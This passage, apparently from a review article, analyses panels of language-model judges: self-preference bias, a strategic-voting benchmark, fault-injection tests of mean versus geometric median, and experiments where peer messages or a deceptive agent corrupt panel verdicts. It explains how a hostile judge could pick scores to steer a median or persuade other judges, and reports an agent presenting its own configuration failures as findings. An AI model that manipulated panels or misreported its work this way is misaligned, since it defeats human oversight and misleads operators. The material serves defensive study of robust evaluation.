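| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

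Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores too close to zero to classify. Some of these scores mean little, because seven judges were right on fewer than 80% of the clear pairs. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking were right on only 55% and 51%, surprisingly low for such strong models. The prompt required a single-letter answer, which may not have suited reasoning models. Of the 13 more accurate judges, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three were within eight points of neutral.

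More capable judges were not reliably less biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate judge on the clear pairs and also the most biased towards itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 22.6 points, while the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 was equally accurate and almost neutral. The figures show little trend either way, although Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models often have larger biases. Among the 13 more accurate judges, whose accuracies all lie between 81% and 87%, the correlation between accuracy and bias is only about 0.15.

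### What the controls leave out

The baseline that Yang and colleagues subtract corrects for judges that are swayed by the order of the answers. They argue that it also removes a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but their definition does not support this. Every pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer as the target once, so a judge that always picks the longer answer chooses the target in one case and rejects it in the other. The baseline is half the rate at which the judge sticks to its choice when the order changes, so it can never exceed 50%. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself.

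The measure of quality is also uncertain. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the margin for treating answers as equal. Averaging their scores reduces random error but not errors they share. If both overrate Claude's answers, for instance, the study will pair those answers with better ones. Claude will then seem biased against itself when it correctly chooses the other answer. Yang and colleagues checked their pairs against the judgments of three human experts, who grouped answers of similar quality. The pairs and the experts' groupings agreed on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample.

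*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, controls for quality by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give the same answer. If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the model has favoured its own answer by two places. This method can detect bias even in a model whose answers seldom come first, which a count of wins might miss.

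All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, even after adjustments for the order of the answers and for how generously each judge scored. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, although one would expect it to increase, so anonymising answers is a poor safeguard. Detailed marking instructions did not help much either. Seven of the eight judges still favoured themselves when the researchers removed the rubric, and the effect was no stronger with the rubric than without it.

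It is unclear why every judge favoured itself in the medical study while Yang and colleagues' judges were divided. The studies used different tasks and measures. As in the medical study, every judge tested in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) favoured its own output, though GPT-4o did so only weakly. These judges were multimodal, meaning they assess material such as images as well as text. Some also favoured models from their own family.

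The medical study's method shares a weakness with Yang and colleagues' method. A judge that values brief answers, and writes them, will rank its own answers higher than other judges do. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lists this kind of stylistic preference among several explanations for earlier findings. A model may also prefer text that seems familiar, or recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason. Earlier research had linked self-preference to self-recognition, but only by correlation.

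The cause of the bias makes little difference to a developer whose model gains from it, but it matters for choosing a remedy. Hiding names or disguising the author's style can help only if the judge responds to authorship or style. Yang and colleagues tried a remedy that does not depend on the cause. Instead of scoring each answer separately, a judge chose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the answer that won most of the five comparisons won overall. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-favouring judges by an average of 31.5%. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three averaged a much smaller reduction. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes slightly increased the bias.

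### When the other answer is better

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Researchers could use similar tasks to test for self-preference by having a model choose between its own work and better work by a person.

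A model that chooses its own answer over a better one may be favouring its own work, or it may have failed to recognise the faults. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low, so that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A judge that cannot see such a mistake will overrate the report, whoever wrote it.

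A judge may also prefer AI writing in general. heise online's *AI systems prefer their own texts* describes experiments in which older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tended to choose AI-written text over human-written text. To distinguish this from self-preference, researchers would need to show the same judge a second model's work with similar faults. If the judge also preferred that work to the human's, choosing its own work over the human's would not be evidence that it favors itself in particular.

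### What self-preference does to a panel

A judge's bias can affect a panel's verdict even if the judge has no information about the panel. LongCat-Flash-Chat's baseline of 43.4% implies that it gave the same verdict in both answer orders on about 87% of pairs. If it was equally consistent when its own answer was in the pair, and order alone decided the remaining 13%, it would choose its own answer about 81% of the time in a single comparison.

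Suppose this judge joins a panel whose other members choose at random between two equally good answers. With three judges, LongCat's answer will win about 65% of the time instead of 50%. The figure falls to about 62% with five judges and about 58% with nine. A small advantage like this can reorder closely matched models in a ranking because it recurs in every comparison.

When the answers differ in quality, self-preference harms the panel only on items where the judge's own answer is worse, because a judge that always chose its own answer would otherwise be right. On those items, such a judge would have the same effect as the saboteur in the earlier calculations.

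Judges from competing developers can partly offset each other's biases. If one judge favours model A and another favours model B to the same degree, their biases roughly cancel when the panel compares A with B. But when the panel compares A with a model whose developer has no judge on the panel, no opposing bias offsets the one towards A. A panel with judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore treat those three companies' models fairly against one another and still disadvantage other developers' models.

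None of this requires strategy. Yang and colleagues' judges compared two answers and gave their verdict as a letter, with no panel to influence. Researchers have also made hostile judges by instructing models to deceive or by corrupting them in training, but in those cases the motive comes from the experimenter.

### A benchmark for strategic voting

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test that could show whether language models can find a strategic vote. The model is one of five voters choosing among three to five candidates. The prompt gives it a ranking of the candidates to treat as its true preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. The model then submits a ballot.

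The elections are small enough for a computer to try every ballot the model could cast, so no human has to assess the model's reasoning. With five candidates there are 120 possible rankings, or 32 possible ballots under approval voting, where a voter approves any number of candidates. The program finds who would win if the model voted honestly. It then substitutes each possible ballot, finds the new winner, and records every ballot that produces a winner the model ranks higher than the original winner.

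In the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, the third judge made A win by moving B to last place. The program would try all 24 rankings for that judge. If ties go to B, only two rankings make A win, and both put A first and B last. If ties go to A, six do. A judge that chose a ranking at random would make A win 8% or 25% of the time, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

The full benchmark contains 600 elections under five voting rules. A dishonest ballot can help the model in half of them, and the rest test whether it misreports when it has nothing to gain. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues planned to run four models with four prompts each, for a total of 9,600 responses. One prompt asks for an honest vote, one tells the model to get the best winner it can, one stresses the importance of honest voting, and one casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

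The paper gives baselines but no results for language models. In elections where a voter could gain by misreporting its preferences, a voter that always reports honestly never does. A voter that picks valid ballots at random finds a profitable misreport in 22.0% of these elections, ranging from 12.8% under the points system in the example to 29.9% under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round. A perfect strategist would succeed every time, and the winner would be an average of 1.26 places higher in the strategist's own ranking.

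The benchmark's "false manipulation" measure needs careful interpretation because it counts any ballot that differs from the honest one when no profitable misreport exists. The random voter submits such a ballot 92.8% of the time. Under plurality voting, a model that carelessly swapped its fourth and fifth choices would count as a manipulator, even though only the first choice affects the result.

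High scores with the prompt that asks for the best possible winner would mainly measure skill. A model that misreported its preferences when told to vote honestly would be more worrying, but those preferences would still come from the prompt. To connect the benchmark with self-preference, researchers could include the judge's own answer among the candidates, give the judge no instructions about whom to favour, and vary the other ballots. If the judge ranked its answer's closest rival last only when that made its own answer win, that would be good evidence of strategic voting in its own interest.

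### Deployed panels

It is not yet known whether one interested judge has ever swayed a panel in real use. The self-preference studies are experiments, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues generated their elections by computer. An operator that keeps each judge's votes could look for such a case among the items where the other judges split evenly and one judge decided the verdict. Human reviewers could then recheck those items without knowing which model wrote which answer. If the deciding judge favoured its own developer's models much more often than the human reviewers did, its bias would have changed real verdicts, though the votes alone might not show whether the bias was deliberate.

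## Fault-injection experiments: a corrupted judge on a scoring panel

Researchers can test how a bad judge affects a panel by replacing some of the panel's scores with false ones, a method called fault injection. In an experiment with 13 open models, a type of median was hundreds of times more accurate than an average when the false scores were far outside the scale. Simply checking that scores fall within the scale would remove most of that advantage. The median had a smaller advantage when the false scores were within the scale, but the experiment did not include a judge that chose its scores to exploit the median.

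### Why scores differ from ballots

A corrupted judge has only one vote in a majority vote, but when a panel averages scores, the judge's influence depends on how extreme its score is. Suppose three judges rate an answer from 0 to 5 and give it 4.0, 4.2 and 0. The mean is 2.73, far below the first two scores. The median, or middle score, is 4.0, and it would still be 4.0 if the third judge had given 3.9.

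A trimmed mean, which is a compromise between the mean and the median, drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. On a panel of three, dropping one score at each end leaves only the median, so trimming differs from taking the median only on larger panels. The operator also has to guess how many judges might be bad, because dropping too few scores leaves false ones in the average and dropping too many needlessly discards honest ones.

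### The claim that averaging has unbounded bias

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) analyses the averaging of judges' scores with a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. On each item, a judge works properly with probability 1 − *α*, and its score varies around the true score but is right on average. With probability *α* the judge fails, and its score can be anything. The model assumes nothing about how false scores arise, so it covers both malfunctions and sabotage.

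Let *y*\* be the true score, *N* the number of judges, *α<sub>i</sub>* the failure rate of judge *i*, and *μ<sub>i</sub>* that judge's average score when it fails. The bias of the panel's mean is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,(\mu_i - y^{*})$$

To prove that this bias has no limit, Acharya and colleagues suppose that one judge sometimes fails and the others are unbiased. If the failing judge's false scores are *NB*/*α<sub>i</sub>* above the truth, the panel's bias is exactly *B*, and *B* can be any number. Adding judges does not limit the bias, because a more extreme false score can always offset the larger panel.

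The proof requires very extreme scores. If one of three judges fails on 10% of items, its false scores must be 30 points too high to raise the panel's average by one point over many items, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 5.

On a scale of width *K*, one judge among *N* can shift the mean by at most *K*/*N*. On a scale from 0 to 5, that is 1.67 points on a panel of three, 1 point on a panel of five and 0.56 on a panel of nine. The bias is unbounded only if the panel accepts scores outside the scale. Acharya and colleagues remark that the software that reads a judge's output keeps scores within the scale. But on one of their benchmarks, scored from 0 to 4, the recorded scores went as low as −1, so an operator should check the range explicitly.

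Part of the result still holds after this check. If every judge fails on a fraction *α* of items, the bias of the mean score can reach *αK* on a scale from 0 to *K*, regardless of panel size. For example, a 10% failure rate on a scale from 0 to 5 can bias the mean by up to half a point.

### The geometric median

Judges often score several attributes of an answer, such as its helpfulness and correctness. The operator can take the median of each attribute separately, which statisticians call the coordinate-wise median. Acharya and colleagues instead recommend the geometric median. It treats each judge's set of scores as a point *y<sub>i</sub>* in space, and finds the point *z* with the smallest total distance to all of them:

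$$\hat{y} = \underset{z}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - y_i \rVert$$

For a single attribute and an odd number of judges, this is the ordinary median. For two or more attributes there is no general formula, so a computer approaches the answer in steps, using a method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937:

1. Start from the mean of the judges' points.
2. Measure the distance from the current estimate to each judge's point.
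3. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by that distance. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero.
4. Take the weighted average of the points as the new estimate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimate barely moves.

Suppose two honest judges score an answer (4, 4) and (4, 3) on two attributes, and a third fails and gives (0, 0). The mean is (2.67, 2.33). The three judges' distances from it are 2.13, 1.49 and 3.54, so their weights are 0.47, 0.67 and 0.28. The next estimate is (3.21, 2.73), which is closer to the honest judges, and further rounds bring it to (4, 3). The calculation takes microseconds, while each judge takes seconds to produce its scores.

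The coordinate-wise median is also (4, 3) in this case. The two methods differ when one honest judge scores higher on the first coordinate and the other scores higher on the second. If they give (4, 2) and (2, 4), and a hostile judge gives (5, 5), the coordinate-wise median is (4, 4), a higher total than either honest judge gave. The mean is (3.67, 3.67), and the geometric median is about (3.58, 3.58).

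Acharya and colleagues use a less convincing example, in which the true scores are (2.5, 2.5) and a corrupted judge gives (0, 5). They argue that the coordinate-wise median cannot detect the problem because 0 and 5 are both possible scores, but it doesn't need to. If the other three judges score close to 2.5 on both attributes, both medians stay close to 2.5.

### What a breakdown point of one half means

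An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push it arbitrarily far off. For the mean it is 1/*N*, because one sufficiently extreme score is enough. For the geometric median it is ⌈*N*/2⌉/*N*, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is *N*/2 rounded up. This approaches one half as the panel grows. No rule can have a higher breakdown point than the geometric median if adding a constant to every judge's score always adds the same constant to the rule's result.

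A panel of three can therefore tolerate at most one corrupted judge, and a panel of five at most two, but only in the sense that the error can't grow without limit. A result by the mathematician Stanislav Minsker, which Acharya and colleagues build on, gives a specific bound. If two of three judges are within a distance *r* of the true scores, the geometric median is within 1.15*r*, whatever the third judge does. The bound therefore loosens as the two honest judges become less accurate.

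The paper's main theorem combines this result with a probability that enough judges are close to the truth. It guarantees little for small panels. With three independent judges, the error bound holds with probability at most about 31%, even if no judge ever fails. Acharya and colleagues also extend the theorem to judges that share errors, but they acknowledge that this version gives no useful probability for three judges. Their older abstract gave an error rate that fell as the panel grew, but they withdraw that claim in the full paper, where the new bound does not shrink with more judges.

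### Thirteen judges and four kinds of false score

The experiment used 13 open models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, all scoring with the same instructions. Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three and compared the panels' scores with reference scores on three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2, with 1,000 responses that people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes
- UltraFeedback, with 1,000 responses that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes
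- HelpSteer 3, where the target is a single number from −4 to 4 for how much better one response is than another. According to the workshop version of the paper by Acharya and colleagues, this part used only 100 samples.

They then replaced each judge's scores with false ones at a fixed rate, from 10% to 50%. The panel always had three members, and any of them could fail on any item. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

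| False scores | How the researchers made them | Mean compared with geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute, as when software cannot read a judge's output | Errors within about 0.3 of each other |
| Inverted | The mirror image of the true score, such as 1 instead of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 | Errors within about 0.3 of each other |
| Random extremes | The lowest or highest possible score on each attribute, at random | 1.45 for the mean, 1.18 for the geometric median (HelpSteer 2, 30% false) |
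| Far off the scale | The true score plus 10, plus a random error that is often huge | 4,951 for the mean, 9.2 for the geometric median (HelpSteer 2, 40% false) |

The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median except with random extremes, where it did worse. Without any false scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's, and typically 0.9% larger.

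One would expect this small loss of accuracy if the judges shared many of their errors. With three independent judges whose errors follow a normal distribution, the ordinary median of a single score has a typical error about 16% larger than the mean's, because it uses less of the information in the scores. If the judges make the same mistake, neither rule removes it, so the choice between them matters less. Using several attributes also reduces the geometric median's disadvantage.

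### Which gains survive a range check

The 540-fold gain was measured with false scores far off the scale, and software that rejected any set containing an impossible score would remove practically all of them. The operator could then average the remaining judges. HelpSteer 2 rates each of five attributes from 0 to 4. For a true score of 2, only about 6% of the false scores would fall within that range on any one attribute, and all five would do so about once in a million times.

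The geometric median also did badly here. An error of 9.2 is more than twice the width of the scale. A panel that gave every answer a 2 would never be off by more than 2 points on any attribute. The geometric median can't withstand the failure of two judges out of three, and when 40% of the scores are false, at least two fail on 35% of the items. A range check would have protected the panel better than either rule did without one.

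The gain with random extremes remains, because every false score is possible, but it is much smaller, at about 19%. The paper's summary of its contributions nevertheless claims improvements of up to three orders of magnitude for this kind of corruption too.

Acharya and colleagues also emphasise that when 30% of all scores were random extremes, the geometric median of a three-judge panel with 38 billion parameters in total had a lower error (1.18) than Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion (1.55). But a single judge has no other scores to offset a false one, and the ordinary mean of the same panel also had a lower error, 1.45. Roughly a quarter of the panel's advantage therefore came from having three judges, and the rest from using the geometric median instead of the mean.

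The two rules gave similar results when the false scores were zeros or inverted. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to false scores that fall near the middle of the scale, which change the average little. That cannot fully explain the result for zeros on HelpSteer 2, where 0 is the lowest possible score.

A simple calculation suggests another reason. Suppose three judges score perfectly unless they fail, their failures are independent, and every failed judge gives the same false score. If one judge fails, the median is still exactly right, while the mean is off by a third of the false score's error. If two fail, the median equals the false score and the mean is off by two thirds of its error. The median has the smaller root-mean-square error only if each judge fails on fewer than one item in six. The experiment's failure rates, from 10% to 50%, lie on both sides of this limit. With random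 extremes, two failed judges usually give different false scores, so they are less likely to pull the geometric median in the same direction.

### How often judges fail without an attacker

The researchers also counted how often the software could not read a judge's scores. This happened on 0.6% of HelpSteer 2 items on average, 3.4% of HelpSteer 3 items and almost no UltraFeedback items. The experiment's lowest rate of false scores was 10%, about three times the highest of these averages. It is therefore unclear whether the geometric median's benefits would outweigh its small drawback at ordinary failure rates.

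Some judges failed much more often than the reported average of 3.4%. Acharya and colleagues give a rate of 33% on HelpSteer 3 for Gemma-4B, the smallest model. But the rates they show for the 13 open judges, which produce that average, go no higher than 16%. The 33% is the maximum for a larger group that also includes three Claude models, so it probably belongs to one of those.

Unreadable or missing output can greatly increase a majority vote's error. In the study of student programs by Jain and colleagues, about 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or missing, according to *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a page from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore. The majority vote's largest error was 14.8 percentage points with those gaps in the data and 4.8 after the researchers repaired them.

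Software can detect when it has failed to read a judge's output, and can then query the judge again or leave it out, so an operator doesn't need a special kind of median for this problem. Recording the failure as a score of 0 hides the failure and gives the panel a false score.

### When the mean does better

As a control, Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the true score plus a moderate random error (standard deviation 0.8 points), keeping the result within the scale. The mean did slightly better than either median, as theory predicts when errors are random and centred on the truth.

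All three methods became more accurate as the researchers replaced more scores. The replacements were evidently better than the judges' own scores, which were typically off by about one point on HelpSteer 2. The control confirms that the geometric median's advantage depends on the false scores being biased, not merely imprecise. The control does not show which kind of error real judges make. Acharya and colleagues call a large test on natural failures the most important next step.

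The data also suggest that judges can be biased even when they are working properly. Twelve of the 13 open judges rated the honesty of UltraFeedback responses higher on average than GPT-4 did, most of them by 0.3 to 0.7 points. GPT-4's ratings were the reference, so the difference may be due to GPT-4 being too strict. But if the judges were too generous, the median of their scores would be too high. The contamination model doesn't account for this problem, because it treats every judge that has not failed as right on average.

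Acharya and colleagues also measured how often judges came close to the reference scores on the same items and estimated that a panel of three was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

### What a careful adversary can do to a median

Suppose two honest judges give scores of 3 and 4.5. A third judge can place the median anywhere from 3 to 4.5. A score in that range becomes the median, a lower score makes the median 3, and a higher score makes it 4.5. A hostile judge that wants a high result can give 4.5, which looks no more suspicious than the honest judge's identical score.

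Averaging would limit how far this judge could raise the panel's score, since even a score of 5 would bring the mean only to 4.17. But the judge could lower the mean further than the median, because a score of 0 would bring the mean down to 2.5, while the median cannot fall below 3. In general, one judge on a panel of three can move the median anywhere between the two honest scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, it can move the mean by at most 1.67 points, so it can move the median more than the mean when the honest scores differ by more than that. With several attributes, it can pull the geometric median to either honest judge's scores.

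If a panel has an odd number of judges and its score only determines whether an answer passes, using the median is the same as taking a majority vote, because the median reaches the pass mark exactly when most of the scores do. For example, if the pass mark is 4 and two judges give 3 and 4.5, their votes split and the third judge decides. The earlier calculations for hostile votes therefore apply unchanged, including the severe loss of accuracy on panels of three.

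A larger panel gives the operator more choice. The table below shows how far one hostile judge can move the result on a panel of five, with scores from 0 to 5. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores.

| Four honest scores | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 3.24 to 4.24 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 4.0 to 4.1 |
| 3.0, 3.0, 4.5, 4.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 3.0 to 4.5 | 3.5 to 4.0 |

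When the honest judges nearly agree, the median and the trimmed mean both leave the hostile judge almost no influence. When the honest judges split into two camps, the median gives the hostile judge the most influence of the three rules and the trimmed mean gives it the least. But trimming one score from each end protects against only one hostile judge. If two hostile judges gave the same extreme score, one of those scores would remain in the average.

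The experiment did not test an adversary like this. Its false scores followed fixed recipes that did not depend on the other judges' scores or the aggregation rule. They also appeared at random across all three judges, so no judge was hostile on every item. A permanently hostile judge would be realistic, since *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can corrupt a judge through its training data. One such judge on a panel of three would never exceed the geometric median's breakdown point, but it could choose between the honest judges' scores whenever they disagreed.

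## Interaction experiments: judges that read other participants' messages

A silent hostile judge can change the verdict only when the other votes are evenly split, but one that can message the other judges before they vote doesn't need a split. In one experiment, a misleading message that all the judges read made a panel of six wrongly flag every harmless item. In another, one deceptive agent among seven cut a group's accuracy by half. Keeping the votes secret until all the judges have voted prevents this, but it also prevents honest judges from correcting one another, which they sometimes do.

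Suppose a panel of five has one hostile member, and each honest judge is right 80% of the time. If nobody communicates, the majority is right 81.9% of the time. Now suppose the hostile judge also sends a message, and has a 20% chance of talking each honest judge out of a correct verdict. Each honest judge is then right 64% of the time, and the majority 54.5%. On a panel of nine, the same message lowers the majority's accuracy from 94.4% to 68.5%. That drop is about seven times as large as the one caused by the hostile vote alone.

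### Six peers who all give the wrong answer

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six safety datasets of 200 items each. Each model first judged an item as safe or unsafe alone, then judged it again after reading six lines of text from supposed peers. In the main condition, all six peers gave the wrong label, in phrases such as "My current choice is A". In the control condition, all six abstained.

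One item is a question about the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged it alone, and all six called it unsafe after reading that six peers had done so.

The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did. The table shows how often the models and the panel wrongly flagged harmless items. The last column gives the panel's expected rate if the models had the same error rates in each condition but made their errors independently.

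| What the models saw | Average model | Panel | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six peers who gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

Silent peers alone doubled the panel's false alarms, from 21.6% to 43.0%. Some models may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. On three of the datasets, OLMo-2-7B called every item unsafe when silent peers were present, and gemma-2-9B answered "unsafe" in all but 24 of 1,800 judgments. Because those two models nearly always voted "unsafe", the wrong message needed only two more votes from the other four. However, the result doesn't depend on this particular panel. Hu and Qu also formed all 20 possible panels of three, which wrongly flagged at least 99.6% of harmless items on average.

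The effect was much smaller with fewer wrong peers. On items a model had first called safe, one wrong peer raised the rate of switching to "unsafe" by about 12 percentage points, while six wrong peers brought it to 96%. The 12-point average includes two models that already switched on nearly every item when the peers were silent. For the other two models in this test, one wrong peer raised the rate from 6% to 29% in one and from 44% to 78% in the other.

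A single hostile judge would normally be one peer among several. To have the effect of six peers, it would need to post under several names or write the summary that everyone reads. But Hu and Qu used scripted peers that gave no reasons and could not respond to the models, so their experiment measures the effect of a shared message. A strategic judge that argued its case might be more persuasive. The experiment also doesn't separate social pressure from the effect of simply seeing an answer.

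### Why voting amplifies the shift

If each of six judges wrongly flags a harmless item with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least four do so with probability

$$15p^4(1-p)^2 + 6p^5(1-p) + p^6$$

This is the binomial tail from Condorcet's theorem, applied to errors. The panel's false-alarm rate is 13.3% when *p* is 36.4% and 47.2% when *p* is 56.5%, both lower than *p*. But when *p* is 87.5%, the panel's rate is 97.1%. The panel's rate equals *p* at about 65%, and above that point voting adds errors instead of removing them.

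The observed rate was 100% instead of 97.1% because the models were not equally susceptible. If five judges always flag an item and the sixth flags it a quarter of the time, the average is also 87.5%, but the majority vote flags every item. Similarly, in the real panel, Qwen2.5-32B mostly resisted the message, while the other five models flagged nearly everything after reading it.

This can happen without any further correlation between the judges' errors. The message raises each judge's error rate before the vote, and the vote then works as the theorem predicts for incompetent judges. A median or trimmed mean would not help, because most of the scores are now wrong.

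### Pushing judges towards "safe"

The peer messages produced many false alarms but few missed violations. When a message disagreed with the verdict a model had given when its peers were silent, the model switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time and to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The wrong message raised the average model's rate of missed violations from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rate only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

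This looks reassuring for an operator mainly worried about a saboteur that hides violations, but it depends on the panel's models and the message's wording. Qwen2.5-7B followed pushes in both directions more than 95% of the time. Hu and Qu also tried a message in which a single "senior reviewer" declared a harmful item safe. Among items that each model had correctly called unsafe, Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict to safe for 75.8% and Qwen2.5-7B for 99.4%, while Qwen2.5-32B and gemma-2-9B each did so for about a third. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B never changed their verdicts.

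These rates give a rough estimate of how one such message would affect the panel. If all six models would otherwise flag an item, at least three must switch for the panel to miss it. If they switch independently, this happens about 44% of the time. Independence is doubtful, but the estimate is far above the 7.7% that the peer messages produced.

### Stronger judges and real arguments

The six models in the main experiment are small, and some are several years old. Hu and Qu also tested four OpenAI models on three datasets, with about 40 harmless items in most cases. Peers who gave the wrong answer made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to "unsafe" every time and GPT-4o-mini 78–95% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini switched 8–20% of the time, but the newer GPT-5.4-mini switched 12–58%. Moderate differences between judges can greatly change how often a panel wrongly flags harmless items. By the formula above, a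 panel of six independent judges would flag 1.7% of them if each judge flagged 20%, and 50% if each judge flagged 58%.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged the verdicts of nine larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict changed about 27% of verdicts. Mild doubt, a counterargument and an appeal to expert authority each changed about 20%. When another AI model argued against the verdict for up to ten turns, adapting its arguments to the judge's replies, it changed 62–91% of verdicts, depending on the task. Repeating the question or adding irrelevant text changed only 2–9%. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so these rates would probably be lower on ordinary items.

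Most of the changes made the verdicts worse. This can happen even if judges respond sensibly to criticism, because a challenger that always disputes the first verdict is usually disputing a correct one. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), 68% of first verdicts matched human preferences. Challenges overturned 45% of these and 54% of the rest, so the judges abandoned bad verdicts somewhat more often than good ones, but 64% of the changes were still for the worse. An appeal to authority that always opposed the first verdict reduced agreement with people from 67% to 48%. In a balanced test, where the challenges did not always oppose the judge, the largest drop was 3.3 points. A hostile participant that knows the right answer would argue only against correct verdicts, which would do more harm than the challenges in either test.

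### One deceptive agent among seven

Some systems, such as a "mixture of agents", have no vote. Several models write answers or arguments, a second layer of models reads and improves them, and a final model writes the answer. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, placed deceptive agents in a system with three models in each of the first two layers and one final model.

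In one task, the system answered 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. The final model could not see the text and relied on the arguments of the three second-layer agents. In the worst case, the other agents each saw only part of the text too. Without deception, this system's accuracy was 92.8%. It fell to 44.3% when one second-layer agent argued for a chosen wrong answer and against the right one, little better than the 37.9% that the final model scored on its own without the text.

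The deceptive agent was one of seven in the system but one of only three whose arguments reached the final model. It also benefited from the lack of any independent check. When all the agents except the final model could read the whole text, one deceptive agent did less damage, reducing accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8% with a 70-billion-parameter final model and from 98.2% to 71.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A simple vote would have prevented even these losses, because Wolf and colleagues had given the truthful agents the correct answer, and the two in the second layer would have outvoted the deceptive one every time.

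The second task was AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a system's answers to everyday questions with those of GPT-4. The mixture's length-adjusted win rate was 49.2%. When Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest contributing model, became deceptive, the win rate fell to 37.9%. The final model wins 38.1% by itself, so one deceptive agent eliminated the whole benefit of using several models.

Wolf and colleagues tested four defences, none of which requires known answers:

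| Defence | How it works | Accuracy on texts | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The final model reads all three arguments | 44% | 37.9% |
| Cluster & Prompt | Sort the arguments into two groups by similarity and tell the final model which group each is in | 55% | not tested |
| Dropout & Vote | Run the final model on every possible subset of the arguments and take the most common answer | 61% | not applicable |
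| Dropout & Cluster | Run it on every subset, sort the answers into two groups, and give it only the larger group | 80% | 50.1% |
| Cluster & Filter | Sort the arguments into two groups and discard the smaller one | 82% | 50.2% |
| No deceptive agent | | 93% | 49.2% |

The number of subsets containing the deceptive argument helps explain why Dropout & Vote did so poorly. Three arguments form seven non-empty subsets, and four of them include the deceptive one. If the final model believed that argument whenever it saw it, the vote would always be wrong. Larger systems have the same problem, because each argument is in slightly more than half of the subsets.

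Cluster & Filter takes less compute and worked better, but it assumes that the argument that differs from the others is false. With three arguments in two groups, one argument always stands alone, so the filter discards one even when all three are honest. It would also remove an informed minority, such as the only agent that had seen the relevant page. A deceptive agent that knew about the filter could copy the style and most of the content of the honest arguments and change only the decisive claim.

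### Groups that have to agree

Unlike a majority vote, a discussion that continues until everyone agrees may never produce a verdict. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of language models played a simple consensus game. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded only if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

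Only 41.6% of 600 games without hostile agents succeeded, even though no agent had a preference for which number won. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its games, and the smaller model in 15.8%. Even with no hostile agents present, warning the Qwen3-14B agents that there might be some lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed games ran out of time, and the group seldom settled on an invalid result. With four hostile agents, stopping the game required eight of the 12 votes, so if all four voted to continue, a single honest agent could keep the game going by also voting to continue.

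This is weak evidence that hostile agents cannot steer a group to a wrong answer. Berdoz and colleagues told the hostile agents to prevent agreement, so the agents had no reason to promote a particular number, and the game had no correct answer for them to attack. The result is better evidence about delay, because a saboteur that only wants to block a decision can easily do so if the panel must agree before it acts.

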